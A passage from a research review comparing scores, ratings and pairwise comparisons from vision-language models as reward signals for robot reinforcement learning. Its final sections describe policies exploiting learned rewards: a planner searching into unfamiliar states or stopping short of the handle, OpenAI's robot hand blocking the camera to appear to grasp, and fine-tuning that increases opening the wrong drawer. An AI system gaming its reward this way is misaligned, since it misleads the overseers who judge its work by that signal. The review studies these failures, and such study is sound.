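| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8.9% | 32.3% |

The difference between the formats is large for every judge. In comparisons, the larger Qwen2.5 flipped less often than the smaller one, but the larger Llama flipped more often, so size did not help consistently. All four judges date from 2024.

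A judge that gave every answer a 4 would never flip, so low flip rates could also come from a judge that notices very little. A second experiment suggests this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting rules that a program can check. They paired an answer that followed all three with answers that broke one, two or three, and made the rule-breaking answers sound more confident. Scores still ranked the correct answer first about as often as before, while comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the other answer broke only one or two rules.

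When both answers followed every rule, the right verdict was a tie. With absolute scoring, the judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In pairwise comparisons, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to judge only the formatting.

That reluctance can help or hurt when training a robot. Two drawers that are equally open may both get an Average rating while a comparison favours the brighter one, and a reward model would learn to reward brightness. Two drawers that differ by a centimetre may also both get an Average, and then a comparison can supply information that the ratings lack. Comparisons magnify both kinds of difference, so whether they help depends on how often the small differences between a policy's images are differences in progress. VLMs may also abstain more readily on images than these judges did on text, since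 abstentions in the tests by Wang and colleagues were most common when two images were close.

### What happens with images

Hwang and colleagues came closest to repeating this experiment with pictures. They altered each picture without changing how well it matched its prompt, and checked whether the VLM's score went up. The changes included brightening the picture, adding a black border, drawing boxes around objects and printing the prompt across it. Printing the prompt raised the average score from every VLM tested on every kind of picture, and more than doubled the average from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on animals and indoor scenes. Drawing boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05.

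Smaller effects are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's average score rose in 68% of the combinations of edit and picture type, but about half would rise by chance if the edits had no effect. Brightening changed GPT-4.1's average scores by roughly 0% to 6%.

They then tested comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini. For every prompt, they generated a second picture in the same way as the first and had the VLM compare the two in both orders. In four of the five categories, the first set of pictures won no more often than the second. When they altered the first set with the edit that had raised scores most in each category, it won more often in all four.

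So irrelevant edits sway VLMs in both formats. The experiment can't show which format is worse, because one result is a percentage change in an average score and the other is a change in win rate. A fair test would convert the scores into choices, as Tripathi and colleagues did, and count how often the choice flips in each format for the same pictures and edits.

Scores and comparisons may also fail because the judge makes little use of the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs that choose the better of two written answers to a question about an image. In one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of the pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six VLMs and two benchmarks, including the image never raised agreement by more than about four percentage points.

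The VLMs seem to have relied largely on which answer was more informative, with richer detail, explanation and context. To measure this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer, then calculated the difference in each judge's accuracy between the two groups. An unbiased judge would have a difference near zero. On one benchmark, the difference was 59 points for GPT-4o and 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Making the answers equally long reduced these figures to 45 and 34, so length explains only part of the effect.

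Benchmarks can hide the problem, because the more informative answer is usually the better one. In the original mixture, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and the judges appeared to perform reasonably well. When Zou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to around 55%. When asked the question directly, the VLMs frequently gave the answer they had rejected as judges.

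To reduce the bias, BIRCH has the VLM first correct the candidate answers against the image, then compare the originals with the corrected version. This lowered the bias by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

These experiments used only comparisons, so they don't show that scores would avoid the bias. The options also differed in their text, whereas a VLM comparing two images of a drawer needs the images to choose sensibly. Vu and colleagues found that accuracy fell to about chance when they replaced the images with blank tiles. The finding that seems most likely to carry over is that a VLM can identify the right answer and still base its judgment on something else.

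### When comparing beats scoring

Statisticians studied the choice between the two formats before anyone used VLMs as judges. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed that people's scores are not always as good as their direct comparisons, even though any two scores show which item is higher. They gave online workers seven tasks. Half of the versions asked for a number, and half asked which of two items had the larger one. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

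| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors when people gave numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

On the two remaining tasks, which had no correct answer, the workers who made comparisons also disagreed with one another slightly less. People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

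A comparison still carries less information than a number, so having fewer errors does not settle the matter. Shah and colleagues assumed that every item has a true value, that a score is that value plus random noise of size σ_s, and that a comparison reports the sign of the difference between two values plus noise of size σ_c. With n judgments spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is

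scores: d × σ_s² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ × d × σ_c² / n and (5/κ²) × d × σ_c² / n

The number κ depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, and it is never more than 0.25. Both lines contain d/n, so collecting more judgments improves both formats without changing which one is better. That depends on the ratio of the two kinds of noise, so comparisons are better when the judge is sufficiently more consistent at comparing than at scoring.

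The theorem is vague about what "sufficiently" means. Even with κ at 0.25, it guarantees that comparisons are more accurate only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. A standard approximation for many judgments of closely matched items gives a more useful threshold, under which comparisons are more accurate when σ_c is below about 1.13 × σ_s. If a judge compared two images by privately scoring both and subtracting, its comparisons would have noise of 1.41 × σ_s, because both scores contribute noise. Its comparisons would then have 57% more squared error than its scores. So for comparisons to be more accurate, seeing the images side by side has to remove at least a fifth of the noise that subtraction would leave.

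The workers' answers fit this pattern. Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from five workers per format. For city distances, where scores were much noisier than comparisons, comparisons halved the squared error. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were similarly noisy, scores had very slightly lower squared error, but comparisons still ordered the paragraphs more accurately.

They recommend measuring the noise of both formats on a few examples with known answers before choosing. For the drawer, a researcher could use the 100 image pairs that Gemini-2.0-Flash compared with 84% accuracy. The same VLM would score each image separately, and the researcher would order each pair by its scores, counting a tie as half an error. If the scores ordered only 65% of the pairs correctly, comparisons would probably be the better choice. At 82%, the extra information in a score might well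 make up for the difference. But the theorem assumes random errors, and this check would not reveal whether either format favours bright images. If a policy learns to seek out such errors, the less noisy format could still be worse.

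## Which format has produced better policies?

Two experiments have trained robot policies on comparisons and on single-image judgments with equal numbers of queries, and their results disagree. Wang and colleagues, who had developed a comparison method, got better policies from comparisons on all seven of their tasks. A year later, Luu and colleagues, who had developed a rating method, got better policies from ratings on six of seven groups of tasks.

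### Comparisons against scores

Besides the drawer, ball and cube tasks from Meta-World, Wang and colleagues had policies balance a pole on a cart, fold a cloth, straighten a rope and carry a glass of water to a target. They ran each method five times per task. RL-VLM-F and the VLM Score baseline had the same query limits, which were 20,000 for each Meta-World task, 12,000 each for the rope and the water, 10,000 for the pole and 500 for the cloth.

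The difference is visible in the final scene of some tasks. RL-VLM-F's policies pulled the rope straight and moved the glass to its target without spilling any water. The baselines' policies left the rope partly bent, and either never moved the glass or spilled a lot of water.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons with perfect labels, which they computed from each benchmark's reward function. RL-VLM-F matched or beat these models on six of the seven tasks and fell short only on cloth folding, where it had just 500 queries. On the other six, the VLM's labelling mistakes seem to have done the policies little harm. RL-VLM-F beat the perfect labels at sweeping the cube, where the benchmark's reward includes the unnecessary term for grasping.

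They ran no such test for scores. Training a reward model on the true progress of each image would have shown whether VLM Score lost because Gemini's numbers were bad or because regression works poorly even with good numbers. Christiano and colleagues' experiment without human judges suggests that regression was at least part of the problem, since comparisons beat exact totals on robot tasks even when every label was correct.

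The winning reward, learned by RL-VLM-F, generally rose with progress during a successful attempt but dipped many times. On the drawer and ball tasks, it still peaked where progress was greatest, which was apparently enough for the policy to learn.

### Ratings against comparisons

Luu and colleagues tested ERL-VLM, their rating method, on the same three Meta-World tasks and on 20 household tasks from ALFRED, set in ten kitchens. They grouped the household tasks into picking up, placing, cooling and cleaning objects. A single policy learned all 20 tasks, with the written instruction as part of its input. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels for both methods, and they ran each method three times.

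Each method was limited to 10,000 queries per Meta-World task and 1,500 for ALFRED as a whole. The Meta-World limit is half of Wang and colleagues', but both teams queried once per 100 training steps, so a million-step run uses the same number of queries in either study.

RL-VLM-F did about as well as ERL-VLM on the drawer task, but it did worse on the other two Meta-World tasks and learned almost nothing in ALFRED. At picking up and putting down objects, ERL-VLM even did better than training on the benchmark's own reward, which is given only for success. Luu and colleagues think the learned reward also credited critical steps before success, and they attribute this to their prompt, which has the VLM analyse the robot's behaviour more deeply.

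Ratings also worked on a real robot. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations that Gemini had rated opened a drawer 60% of the time, compared with 37% for one rewarded only at the end of each demonstration and 23% for one trained only to imitate the demonstrations. Luu and colleagues did not train a policy on comparisons in that experiment, so it shows only that ratings can be useful on a real robot.

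Their Meta-World result is weaker than their ALFRED result. When they reran RL-VLM-F with its original code, it matched Wang and colleagues' published results on the drawer and the cube but did worse on the ball. Some of ERL-VLM's lead on the ball task may therefore come from a poor run of RL-VLM-F.

### What 75 queries can teach

Luu and colleagues attribute the collapse in ALFRED to the small number of queries. The 1,500 queries were spread over 20 tasks, which leaves 75 per task, and each comparison shows only which of two attempts is better.

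The gap between ratings and direct comparisons looks large when we count ordered pairs. Suppose a VLM rates 75 attempts, 25 each as Bad, Average and Good. Every Good attempt ranks above every Average one, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 ordered pairs. Good over Bad and Average over Bad give 625 each, for a total of 1,875. Seventy-five direct comparisons order at most 75 pairs, so the ratings order 25 times as many.

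That ratio overstates the advantage, because all 1,875 pairs follow from 75 ratings. A rating on a three-level scale carries at most 1.58 bits of information, and a comparison carries at most 1 bit. Over 75 queries, the ratings carry at most 119 bits and the comparisons at most 75, a ratio of 1.6.

Real ratings are also much less even. If the VLM rates 70 attempts Bad, four Average and one Good, its ratings imply 354 ordered pairs and carry about 30 bits. Comparisons would also yield less information, because only about one random pair in eight would contain attempts of different quality. If the VLM abstains on the rest, 75 queries produce about ten usable labels and at most 10 bits. Ratings may therefore have a larger advantage when success is rare than when ratings are evenly spread, provided the reward model can learn from such lopsided data.

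This assumes the ratings are right. A wrong rating can mislabel many pairs, whereas a wrong comparison mislabels only one. If the VLM rates one of the 25 Bad attempts Good, that attempt ranks above the 25 Average attempts, which were better, and the other 24 Bad ones, which were no worse. It also ties with the 25 that really were Good.

Luu and colleagues measured how often this might happen by having Gemini repeatedly rate images from successful attempts. Counting only Good and Bad ratings, it correctly identified success or failure 90% of the time for the cube, 67% for the ball and 65% for the drawer. If the drawer figure holds equally for successes and failures, and mistakes are independent, Gemini would rate a success above a failure 42% of the time, below it 12% of the time, and the same otherwise. About 78% of the pairs that didn't tie would then be in the right order. In the same group's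 work on PLARE, Gemini's direct comparisons on the drawer were right 70% of the time, but those pairs came from other recordings and included many that were close.

#### Other reasons for the collapse in ALFRED

On ALFRED, ERL-VLM got more feedback from each query than RL-VLM-F did. Its prompt asks for a rating of every step in an attempt, and the examples that Luu and colleagues print have 7 to 15 steps. RL-VLM-F's prompt shows two attempts and asks for one label. If the limit of 1,500 counts requests, ERL-VLM received roughly ten times as many labels as RL-VLM-F. A prompt could also ask for several comparisons at once, so this advantage has little to do with the rating format.

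Ratings probably also made better use of the queries that both methods ran on human demonstrations before training. Most of those comparisons would have been between successful demonstrations of similar quality, but rating each step could still distinguish the final, successful step from the rest.

Pairwise comparisons also leave the reward without a fixed zero point. Luu and colleagues compared attempts only within the same instruction, because it makes little sense to ask whether picking up a tomato went better than cooling an egg. A constant could therefore be added to the rewards for any of the 20 tasks without changing the comparisons. In ALFRED, the robot must finish one instruction before it receives the next, so if the reward model happened to give higher rewards throughout the earlier task, the policy could collect more reward by not finishing it. ERL-VLM's ratings share one scale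 across all the tasks in a batch, which should reduce this problem. Luu and colleagues did not test whether this affected their results, and the effect may have been small.

### What a query costs

Both experiments gave each method the same number of queries but not the same amount of compute, because a comparison sends the VLM two images and a rating sends one. Luu and colleagues point out that a comparison roughly doubles the input and may also double the length of the reply, which matters most when each item is a long sequence of images. Wang and colleagues' comparisons therefore used twice as many images as the scores they outperformed, while ERL-VLM's ratings used half as many as the comparisons they outperformed.

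Abstentions further increase the number of images needed for pairwise comparisons. ERL-VLM trains on every rating it collects, but RL-VLM-F discards a pair when the VLM labels its two items equal. In PLARE, Luu and colleagues got equal labels from Gemini for 3% of pairs on the drawer task and 36% on the plate-sliding task. If each item were a single image, a usable comparison would take 2.1 images at the first rate and 3.1 at the second, while a rating would take one.

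Collecting more scores probably would not have reversed Wang and colleagues' result on the drawer task, because most of the additional scores would have been zeros.

### Rankings of three to five images

One ranking request covers several images. Katkuri and colleagues compared rankings with pairs on three Meta-World tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the VLM and five runs per method. Each run lasted 100,000 steps and began with 9,000 steps of exploration without a VLM, which filled the buffer with varied images. Every round of 500 steps then used four rankings or four pairs. The table gives success rates at the end of training, with the rankings fitted by the Plackett-Luce model.

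| Feedback | Requests per round | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of three | 4 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 4 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Pairs, label straight away | 4 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F's two prompts | 8 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Averaged over the three tasks, rankings of three, four and five reached 45%, 58% and 54%. Pairs reached 55% with one prompt and 53% with two. No format was clearly best, and the true reward did far better than all of them on the door and button tasks.

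These results also test the counting argument from ALFRED. Four rankings of five images imply 40 ordered pairs, ten times as many as four direct comparisons, but the policies trained on rankings were not consistently better. When Katkuri and colleagues trained on pairs split from the same rankings, rankings of five gave the lowest success rate of all on the button task, 7%. Pairs taken from a ranking seem much less useful than the same number of separate comparisons.

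Rankings need fewer requests than RL-VLM-F, but no fewer than pairs that the VLM labels with a single prompt. Rankings of four also sent 16 images per round, while single-prompt pairs sent 8. RL-VLM-F's extra prompt brought no clear benefit here, although Wang and colleagues found that it helped on three of four tasks with older models.

Katkuri and colleagues then cut the budget to one ranking of three images per round, or 182 requests per run. Success on the drawer task fell to 49%, and the five runs ranged from 0% to 85%. Choosing images from different stages of the task recovered most of the loss. In a test with three runs, it gave 93% success, compared with 27% for random images. That difference is larger than any gap between rankings and pairs on the drawer task in the table. If it holds up, which images the VLM sees may matter more than whether it sees two or five at a time.

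Their experiment has no single-image scores, so it can't show whether comparisons or ratings work better. But it weakens the claim that learning from comparisons requires a large number of them. RL-VLM-F opened the drawer 92% of the time after at most 728 comparisons, whereas Luu and colleagues had allowed it 10,000 in a run ten times as long.

### Reruns of RL-VLM-F

Chen and colleagues also reran RL-VLM-F as a baseline for their own method and report that it reached 100% success on six control and robot tasks, including the ball task on which it had struggled in Luu and colleagues' rerun. On four Minecraft tasks, its success rate was between 29% and 53%, so comparisons alone were not enough for consistent success on longer, more open-ended problems.

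The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Chen and colleagues ran each method only three times and tested the best saved version of each policy on five attempts. A policy that worked only briefly during training would still count as a success. In the same tests, the CLIP similarity reward also reached 100% on the ball and the rope, although it had failed on both in Wang and colleagues' tests. It reached 33% on the drawer, where CLIP had preferred the wrong image in 93% of pairs.

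In the PLARE experiments, Luu and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on recorded data, with four runs per method. Its advantage over single-image rewards almost vanished:

| Method | Average success on four Meta-World tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 51.9% |
| RoboCLIP similarity | 50.0% |
| CLIP similarity | 59.5% |
| RL-VLM-F | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 70.0% |
| PLARE's training method with perfect labels | 78.3% |

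About half of the recorded episodes were successful, and a policy can learn a good deal by copying them, so the reward matters less. Luu and colleagues also suggest that RL-VLM-F's reward model needs more tuning when the method can't collect new data. PLARE trained on the same comparisons and did better on average, so the format did not hold RL-VLM-F back here. The problem was probably in how RL-VLM-F turns comparisons into a reward model and then a policy.

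These reruns provide fairly good independent evidence on RL-VLM-F for simple tasks, but none included ERL-VLM, so the claim that ratings beat comparisons still depends on one team's experiments.

### A yes-or-no question with a reference picture

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue that VLMs are better at answering questions than at producing precise numbers, so the reward should depend only on whether the task is done. Their method, VLMeg, calls the VLM at most once per attempt. Before each attempt, a video model fine-tuned on a few expert recordings generates a clip of the robot succeeding from its current starting position. A small network compares every image from the real attempt with the end of that clip. If no image comes close, the program does not call the VLM and the attempt gets no success reward.

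Otherwise, the program picks the closest image and gives it to the VLM along with the starting image and the last frame of the generated clip. The VLM outputs 1 if the robot has completed the task and 0 if it hasn't. The reward for every step of the attempt includes this output and a separate bonus for following the generated clip.

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained from scratch did better with VLMeg than with any other VLM reward they tried, on 12 Meta-World tasks and three tasks with a real robot arm. Two of the other rewards, RoboReward and Robometer, score whole attempts, while VLAC and Robo-Dopamine estimate the progress between two frames. Liu and colleagues say that such models suit policies that already have some skill and do less well from scratch. This is consistent with Gumbsch and colleagues' finding that policies trained with RoboReward solved none of their four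 tasks.

The better result is hard to attribute to the yes-or-no question, since the bonus for following an expert-like clip could account for much of it. The question also involves more than a single image, because the VLM sees reference pictures too. On the task of closing a tap, it judged success correctly 42% of the time when it saw only the robot's current view and 100% of the time with the reference pictures. So the absolute judgment became reliable once the VLM had something to compare the image with, as it does in a pairwise question.

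Liu and colleagues did not test RL-VLM-F, so their result provides little evidence about how pairwise preferences from a general-purpose VLM would have done on the same 12 tasks.

### What changed along with the format

| Experiment | Which did better | What differed besides the format |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Comparisons, on 7 of 7 tasks | Reward loss, images per query |
| Luu and colleagues | Ratings, on 6 of 7 task groups | Reward loss, balanced batches, goal sentences, labels per request in ALFRED |
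| Katkuri and colleagues | No clear winner | Images per query, prompts, whether the VLM could abstain |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes-or-no answers, on 12 of 12 tasks | Reference pictures, exploration bonus, the VLM itself |

Ratings require some change to the loss function, because Bradley-Terry training can't use a score of 0.4. But ERL-VLM changed more than the format required, and without its new loss and balanced batches, policies trained on its ratings often failed on the drawer task, as VLM Score had. RL-VLM-F, which uses comparisons, did about as well as the full ERL-VLM method on that task with its standard loss. Ratings may therefore be able to produce better policies, but comparisons seem to need fewer changes to the training method.

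Luu and colleagues tested the same change of loss on RL-VLM-F. It helped slightly, and they concluded that unclear pairs probably hurt RL-VLM-F more than wrong labels did. They did not try a better way of choosing pairs, which helped most in Katkuri and colleagues' small test.

In both papers, the wording of the goal favoured the method being proposed. Wang and colleagues reused their comparison sentences for scores, while Luu and colleagues reworded the sentences for ratings and left RL-VLM-F with the originals. Luu and colleagues also used a newer VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which may be better at judging a single image than the Gemini-Pro model that supplied most of Wang and colleagues' scores. We therefore can't tell from the two papers how much of the reversal came from rewording the question. Both models date from 2024 or earlier.

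Katkuri and colleagues gave rankings a different advantage by trying three ranking sizes, whereas pairs come in only one. They stress that at least one ranking size did well on every task, but picking the best of three noisy results tends to make rankings look better than they are. They also had to try several cameras and tasks before they found ones that worked, and they say the VLMs struggled with scenes in which the robot had to grasp something.

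All three teams that used RL-VLM-F in live Meta-World training and described their images made the robot transparent: Wang and colleagues, Luu and colleagues in the ERL-VLM experiments, and Katkuri and colleagues. This treats the formats equally, but it removes a difficulty that might affect them differently. Liu and colleagues' test on the tap suggests that the difficulty can be large. The VLM recognised every success when the arm stood near the position it would have in an expert's attempt, but only 20% when the arm stood elsewhere, although nothing blocked the VLM's view. With a visible arm, comparisons might be more accurate than scores, because the VLM could see the arm in both images, or less accurate, because it could mistake the arm's position for progress.

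The small number of runs makes all of these differences less certain. On the door task, five runs of RL-VLM-F, differing only in random seed, ended with success rates of 0%, 15%, 40%, 45% and 95%. With that much variation, reliably detecting a true gap of 15 points, like the one between RL-VLM-F and rankings of five, would take about 90 runs of each method.

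## Is a reward model trained on comparisons harder to exploit in robot control?

A success rate doesn't show whether a policy exploits its reward. If a policy opens the drawer in 40% of attempts, the other 60% may be clumsy failures that earned little reward, or they may have earned as much as a success through some trick. To tell these apart, researchers have to record both the reward the policy received and what it did, as judged by a simulator or a person. Most studies of VLM rewards report only what the policy did.

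The case for training a reward model on comparisons is that the policy never gets its reward directly from the VLM, so it can't search for images that the VLM misjudges. The reward model also learns from thousands of labels, so the VLM's random mistakes mostly cancel out. Methods like RL-VLM-F also keep sending the VLM images of the policy's latest behaviour, so if the policy discovers a trick, the VLM should soon rank it below other behaviour, and the trick should stop earning a high reward.

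Distillation keeps the policy away from the VLM and averages many labels, whether the reward model is trained on comparisons, scores or ratings. VLM Score and ERL-VLM also query the VLM on new images throughout training. So if comparisons give any extra protection, it has to come from better labels in the situations where a policy could exploit errors in the reward.

### Searching the reward model instead of the VLM

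Policies can exploit live VLM rewards. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, with a VLM's running estimate of progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 as the VLM, policies succeeded at least half the time on seven tasks, and with Gemini they did so on five. For each task, the researchers compared the VLM's highest progress estimate with the highest true reward the policy earned. In most of the failures with GPT-5 and Gemini, the estimate was high but the true reward was low, which means the policy had exploited the reward.

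The researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, is a smaller VLM that they trained on 1.2 million examples of progress estimation, many from videos in which they had deliberately spoiled a good attempt. It succeeded on 24 tasks, and when it failed, its estimates were more often low and flat, which gave the policy too little to learn from. When they trained it almost entirely on expert videos, exploitation increased substantially, because the model gave high estimates to states that merely looked close to the goal.

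These results show that live scores are risky, but distillation may not be safe either, because the policy still optimises against a network with errors. That network is much smaller than the VLM and can fail on images the VLM would judge easily.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how much damage this can do when the reward model comes from comparisons. Their robot plans each move and does not train a policy on the reward. At every step, the planner starts from the actions suggested by a policy that imitates ten demonstrations. It makes 256 noisy variations of that plan, each 20 steps long, and adds up the learned reward along each one. It then executes the first action of a weighted average, in which plan i has a weight proportional to

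exp(Ĵᵢ / λ)

Here Ĵᵢ is the plan's total learned reward and λ is a temperature. A large λ weights all plans about equally, while a λ close to 0 gives almost all the weight to the plan with the highest learned reward. Because λ controls how hard the planner searches, the same reward model can be tested under weak and strong optimization. In the main experiments, the planner used the simulator's own physics to predict what each plan would do, so prediction errors couldn't explain a bad result.

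In one task, opening the Meta-World drawer, the imitating policy succeeded every time, with an average true return of 898. Hard search on the true reward raised that to 1,090. The reward models learned from pairs of short clips with the Bradley-Terry loss. Most of the labels came from a program that followed the true reward with some noise. It was right on 86% to 88% of pairs, slightly better than Gemini-2.0-Flash, which was right on 84% for drawer images.

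| Comparisons behind the reward model | True return, gentle search | True return, hard search |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the program | 707 | 504 |
| 500 from the program, reward model sees camera images | 791 | 283 |
| 2,000 from the program | 899 | 948 |
| 300 from a person | 851 | 216 |

With the reward model trained on 500 comparisons, hard search left the drawer shut in nine of 20 runs. With the person's labels, it left the drawer shut in all 20. In one recording, the planner lifted the hand into a part of the workspace that the training data did not cover, where the reward model happened to give high rewards. In another, using the person's labels, it pulled about ten centimetres short of the handle.

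So a policy can find mistakes in a reward model trained on comparisons, even without access to whoever labelled the pairs. Unlike RL-VLM-F, the experiment used labels from a program or a person, small reward models, and a planner to do the searching. Most of the results rest on 10 or 20 runs. The version with camera images is the closest to RL-VLM-F, and it did worse than the version that read the simulator's state when the planner searched hard.

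Language models showed a similar pattern earlier. Bakshi and Bose build on work from 2023 by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained chatbots against a learned reward and fitted how true quality fell as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. For the planner, the change in true return within each task roughly followed

change ≈ a × d − b × d²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the planner's weights have moved from equal weighting. When a is positive, a little search helps before more search does harm, which happened on two simulated walking robots. On the drawer with 500 labels, a was negative, so any search at all made things worse. It became positive at about 1,200 labels.

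On a window-opening task, however, search improved the true return at every number of labels tested, apparently because the reward model ranked the planner's options well there.

### What averaging leaves behind

Adding labels does not always make hard search safe. On the drawer task, 2,000 labels were enough. On a plate-sliding task, 2,000 labels from the same program did not help, and hard search cut the true return from 977 to 319.

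Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that helps explain why. Let e be the reward model's error on a plan, meaning its learned total minus its true total, and let σ be the standard deviation of e across the 256 plans. Let s measure how far the planner has moved from treating all plans equally. If it puts equal weight on its k favourites out of N plans, then s = √(N/k − 1). The bound is

|true gain − gain according to the reward model| ≤ σ × s

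If the planner averages the best 128 of 256 plans, s is 1. If it picks only the best plan, s is about 16, so the same reward model can mislead the planner about 16 times as badly in the worst case.

The reward model's errors affect this bound only through their spread across the plans the planner considers. Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of clips held back from training instead. The drawer model trained with 500 labels ordered 88% of those pairs correctly, but across the planner's own options its totals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. High accuracy on randomly drawn pairs, including a VLM's accuracy as a labeller, is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model scores the plans the planner considers.

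The problem is clearest in the human labels. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing the true rewards and called 55 of them ties. The other 245 choices matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Reward models trained on these labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study but were the worst for planning. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs, and it did as well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they instead dropped the 55 ties and put the remaining pairs in their true order, hard search never opened the drawer.

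The planner therefore needed the information in the close pairs, and RL-VLM-F discards such pairs. Dropping ties did slightly improve PLARE, but PLARE copies preferred behaviour from recordings and has no reward model for a policy to exploit. A three-step rating scale also loses the difference between two close images when both are rated Average, so the finding about close pairs doesn't favour ratings either.

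Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that the labels share. A common defence is to train several reward models on the same labels and subtract a penalty where they disagree, since they are expected to disagree about unfamiliar states. With this penalty, hard search opened the drawer in all ten runs using the program's 500 labels, but in only one of ten using the person's. The five reward models trained on the person's labels made the same mistakes, so their disagreement understated the real error by a factor of up to 2.8. RL-VLM-F's three networks also learn from one set of labels, so they probably share mistakes in the same way.

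### Fresh labels on the policy's own behaviour

Of the repairs Bakshi and Bose tried for a reward model that fails on unfamiliar states, labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. They trained a reward model on 250 comparisons, ran the planner against it, and then labelled another 250 comparisons of the planner's behaviour. Hard search then reached a true return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 comparisons came from the original data. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised the return to 975, above the imitating policy and about level with 2,000 comparisons from the original data.

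The labeller in that experiment was a program that computed its answers from the true reward, so the planner could not exploit it. When the arm drifted into the empty corner, the program still counted the drawer as shut.

Comparisons do not protect against exploits that look like success on the labeller's camera. OpenAI's robot hand blocked the camera's view so that it only appeared to grasp an object. People comparing the clips preferred the ones with the trick, so new comparisons could only strengthen the reward for it. Absolute scores based on the same camera view would not have helped either.

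A VLM can also miss a failure for less dramatic reasons. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed the attempts their VLMs had misjudged and found that the VLMs repeatedly overlooked brief events, misread objects that were only partly in view, and gave moderate progress scores when an object was near its target or lined up with it but not in place. Lee and colleagues describe a similar mistake by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave full marks to an attempt that ended with the toy monkey held above a towel. A comparison would catch some of these mistakes, because the VLM may notice that the monkey touches the towel in one image and not in the other. But the VLM would need an image of a successful attempt to compare with, and early in training the buffer contains few or none.

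Using the same labeller to check the reward model doesn't solve the problem. Bakshi and Bose designed a planner that searches harder the more often the reward model agrees with a judge on 100 pairs of the planner's own options. They prove that independent mistakes by the judge make the planner more cautious, while mistakes the judge shares with the reward model can make it overconfident. When the judge was the researcher whose labels had trained the reward model, the planner opened the drawer in five of ten runs. With the other researcher as judge, it barely searched and opened the drawer every time. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because both researchers called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for ties raised the first result to ten out of ten. Still, a team that labels with one VLM would be wise to audit with a person or a different VLM.

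### Two failures and a difference that doesn't matter

When both images in a pair show failures, the VLM may pick one because of a difference unrelated to the goal, and the reward model then learns to reward that difference. Rating both images Bad would avoid this.

Differences that look like progress are more dangerous. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They fine-tuned a policy that had learned by imitation, using different rewards. One was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The others came from VLMs that judge a single attempt, RoboReward and Robometer (a model trained to judge videos of robots).

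| Reward used in fine-tuning | Change in opening the right drawer | Change in opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |

Before fine-tuning, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong one in 14.1%. The success rate rose with every reward, so a researcher who tracked only that would probably have been satisfied. On a real robot arm, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before fine-tuning. Policies from the same training opened it in 10.0% of trials with the simulator's measure and 24.2% with Robometer.

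Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that penalises a policy for moving far from where it started. If the original policy produces attempt τ with probability π₀(τ), the best policy under the penalty produces it with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ) / β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of attempt becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave an average of 0.64 to attempts that opened the right drawer, 0.61 to attempts that opened the wrong one and 0.32 overall. It ranked the right drawer slightly higher, as it should, but both kinds of attempt were well above the overall average, so both became more common.

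Robometer and RoboReward judge one attempt at a time, but the formula applies however the reward was produced, and Robometer's training even used comparisons between robot attempts. Suppose the reward comes entirely from a VLM's pairwise choices, β is 1, and the policy starts with the same mix of outcomes as Robometer's. The VLM prefers an attempt that opened either drawer to one that opened neither 73% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1. In one version, the VLM can't distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. In the other, it also prefers the right drawer 73% of the time, which adds another gap of 1.

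| Outcome | Before training | VLM can't tell the drawers apart | VLM prefers the right drawer 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drawer | 69% | 45% | 29% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 25% | 16% |
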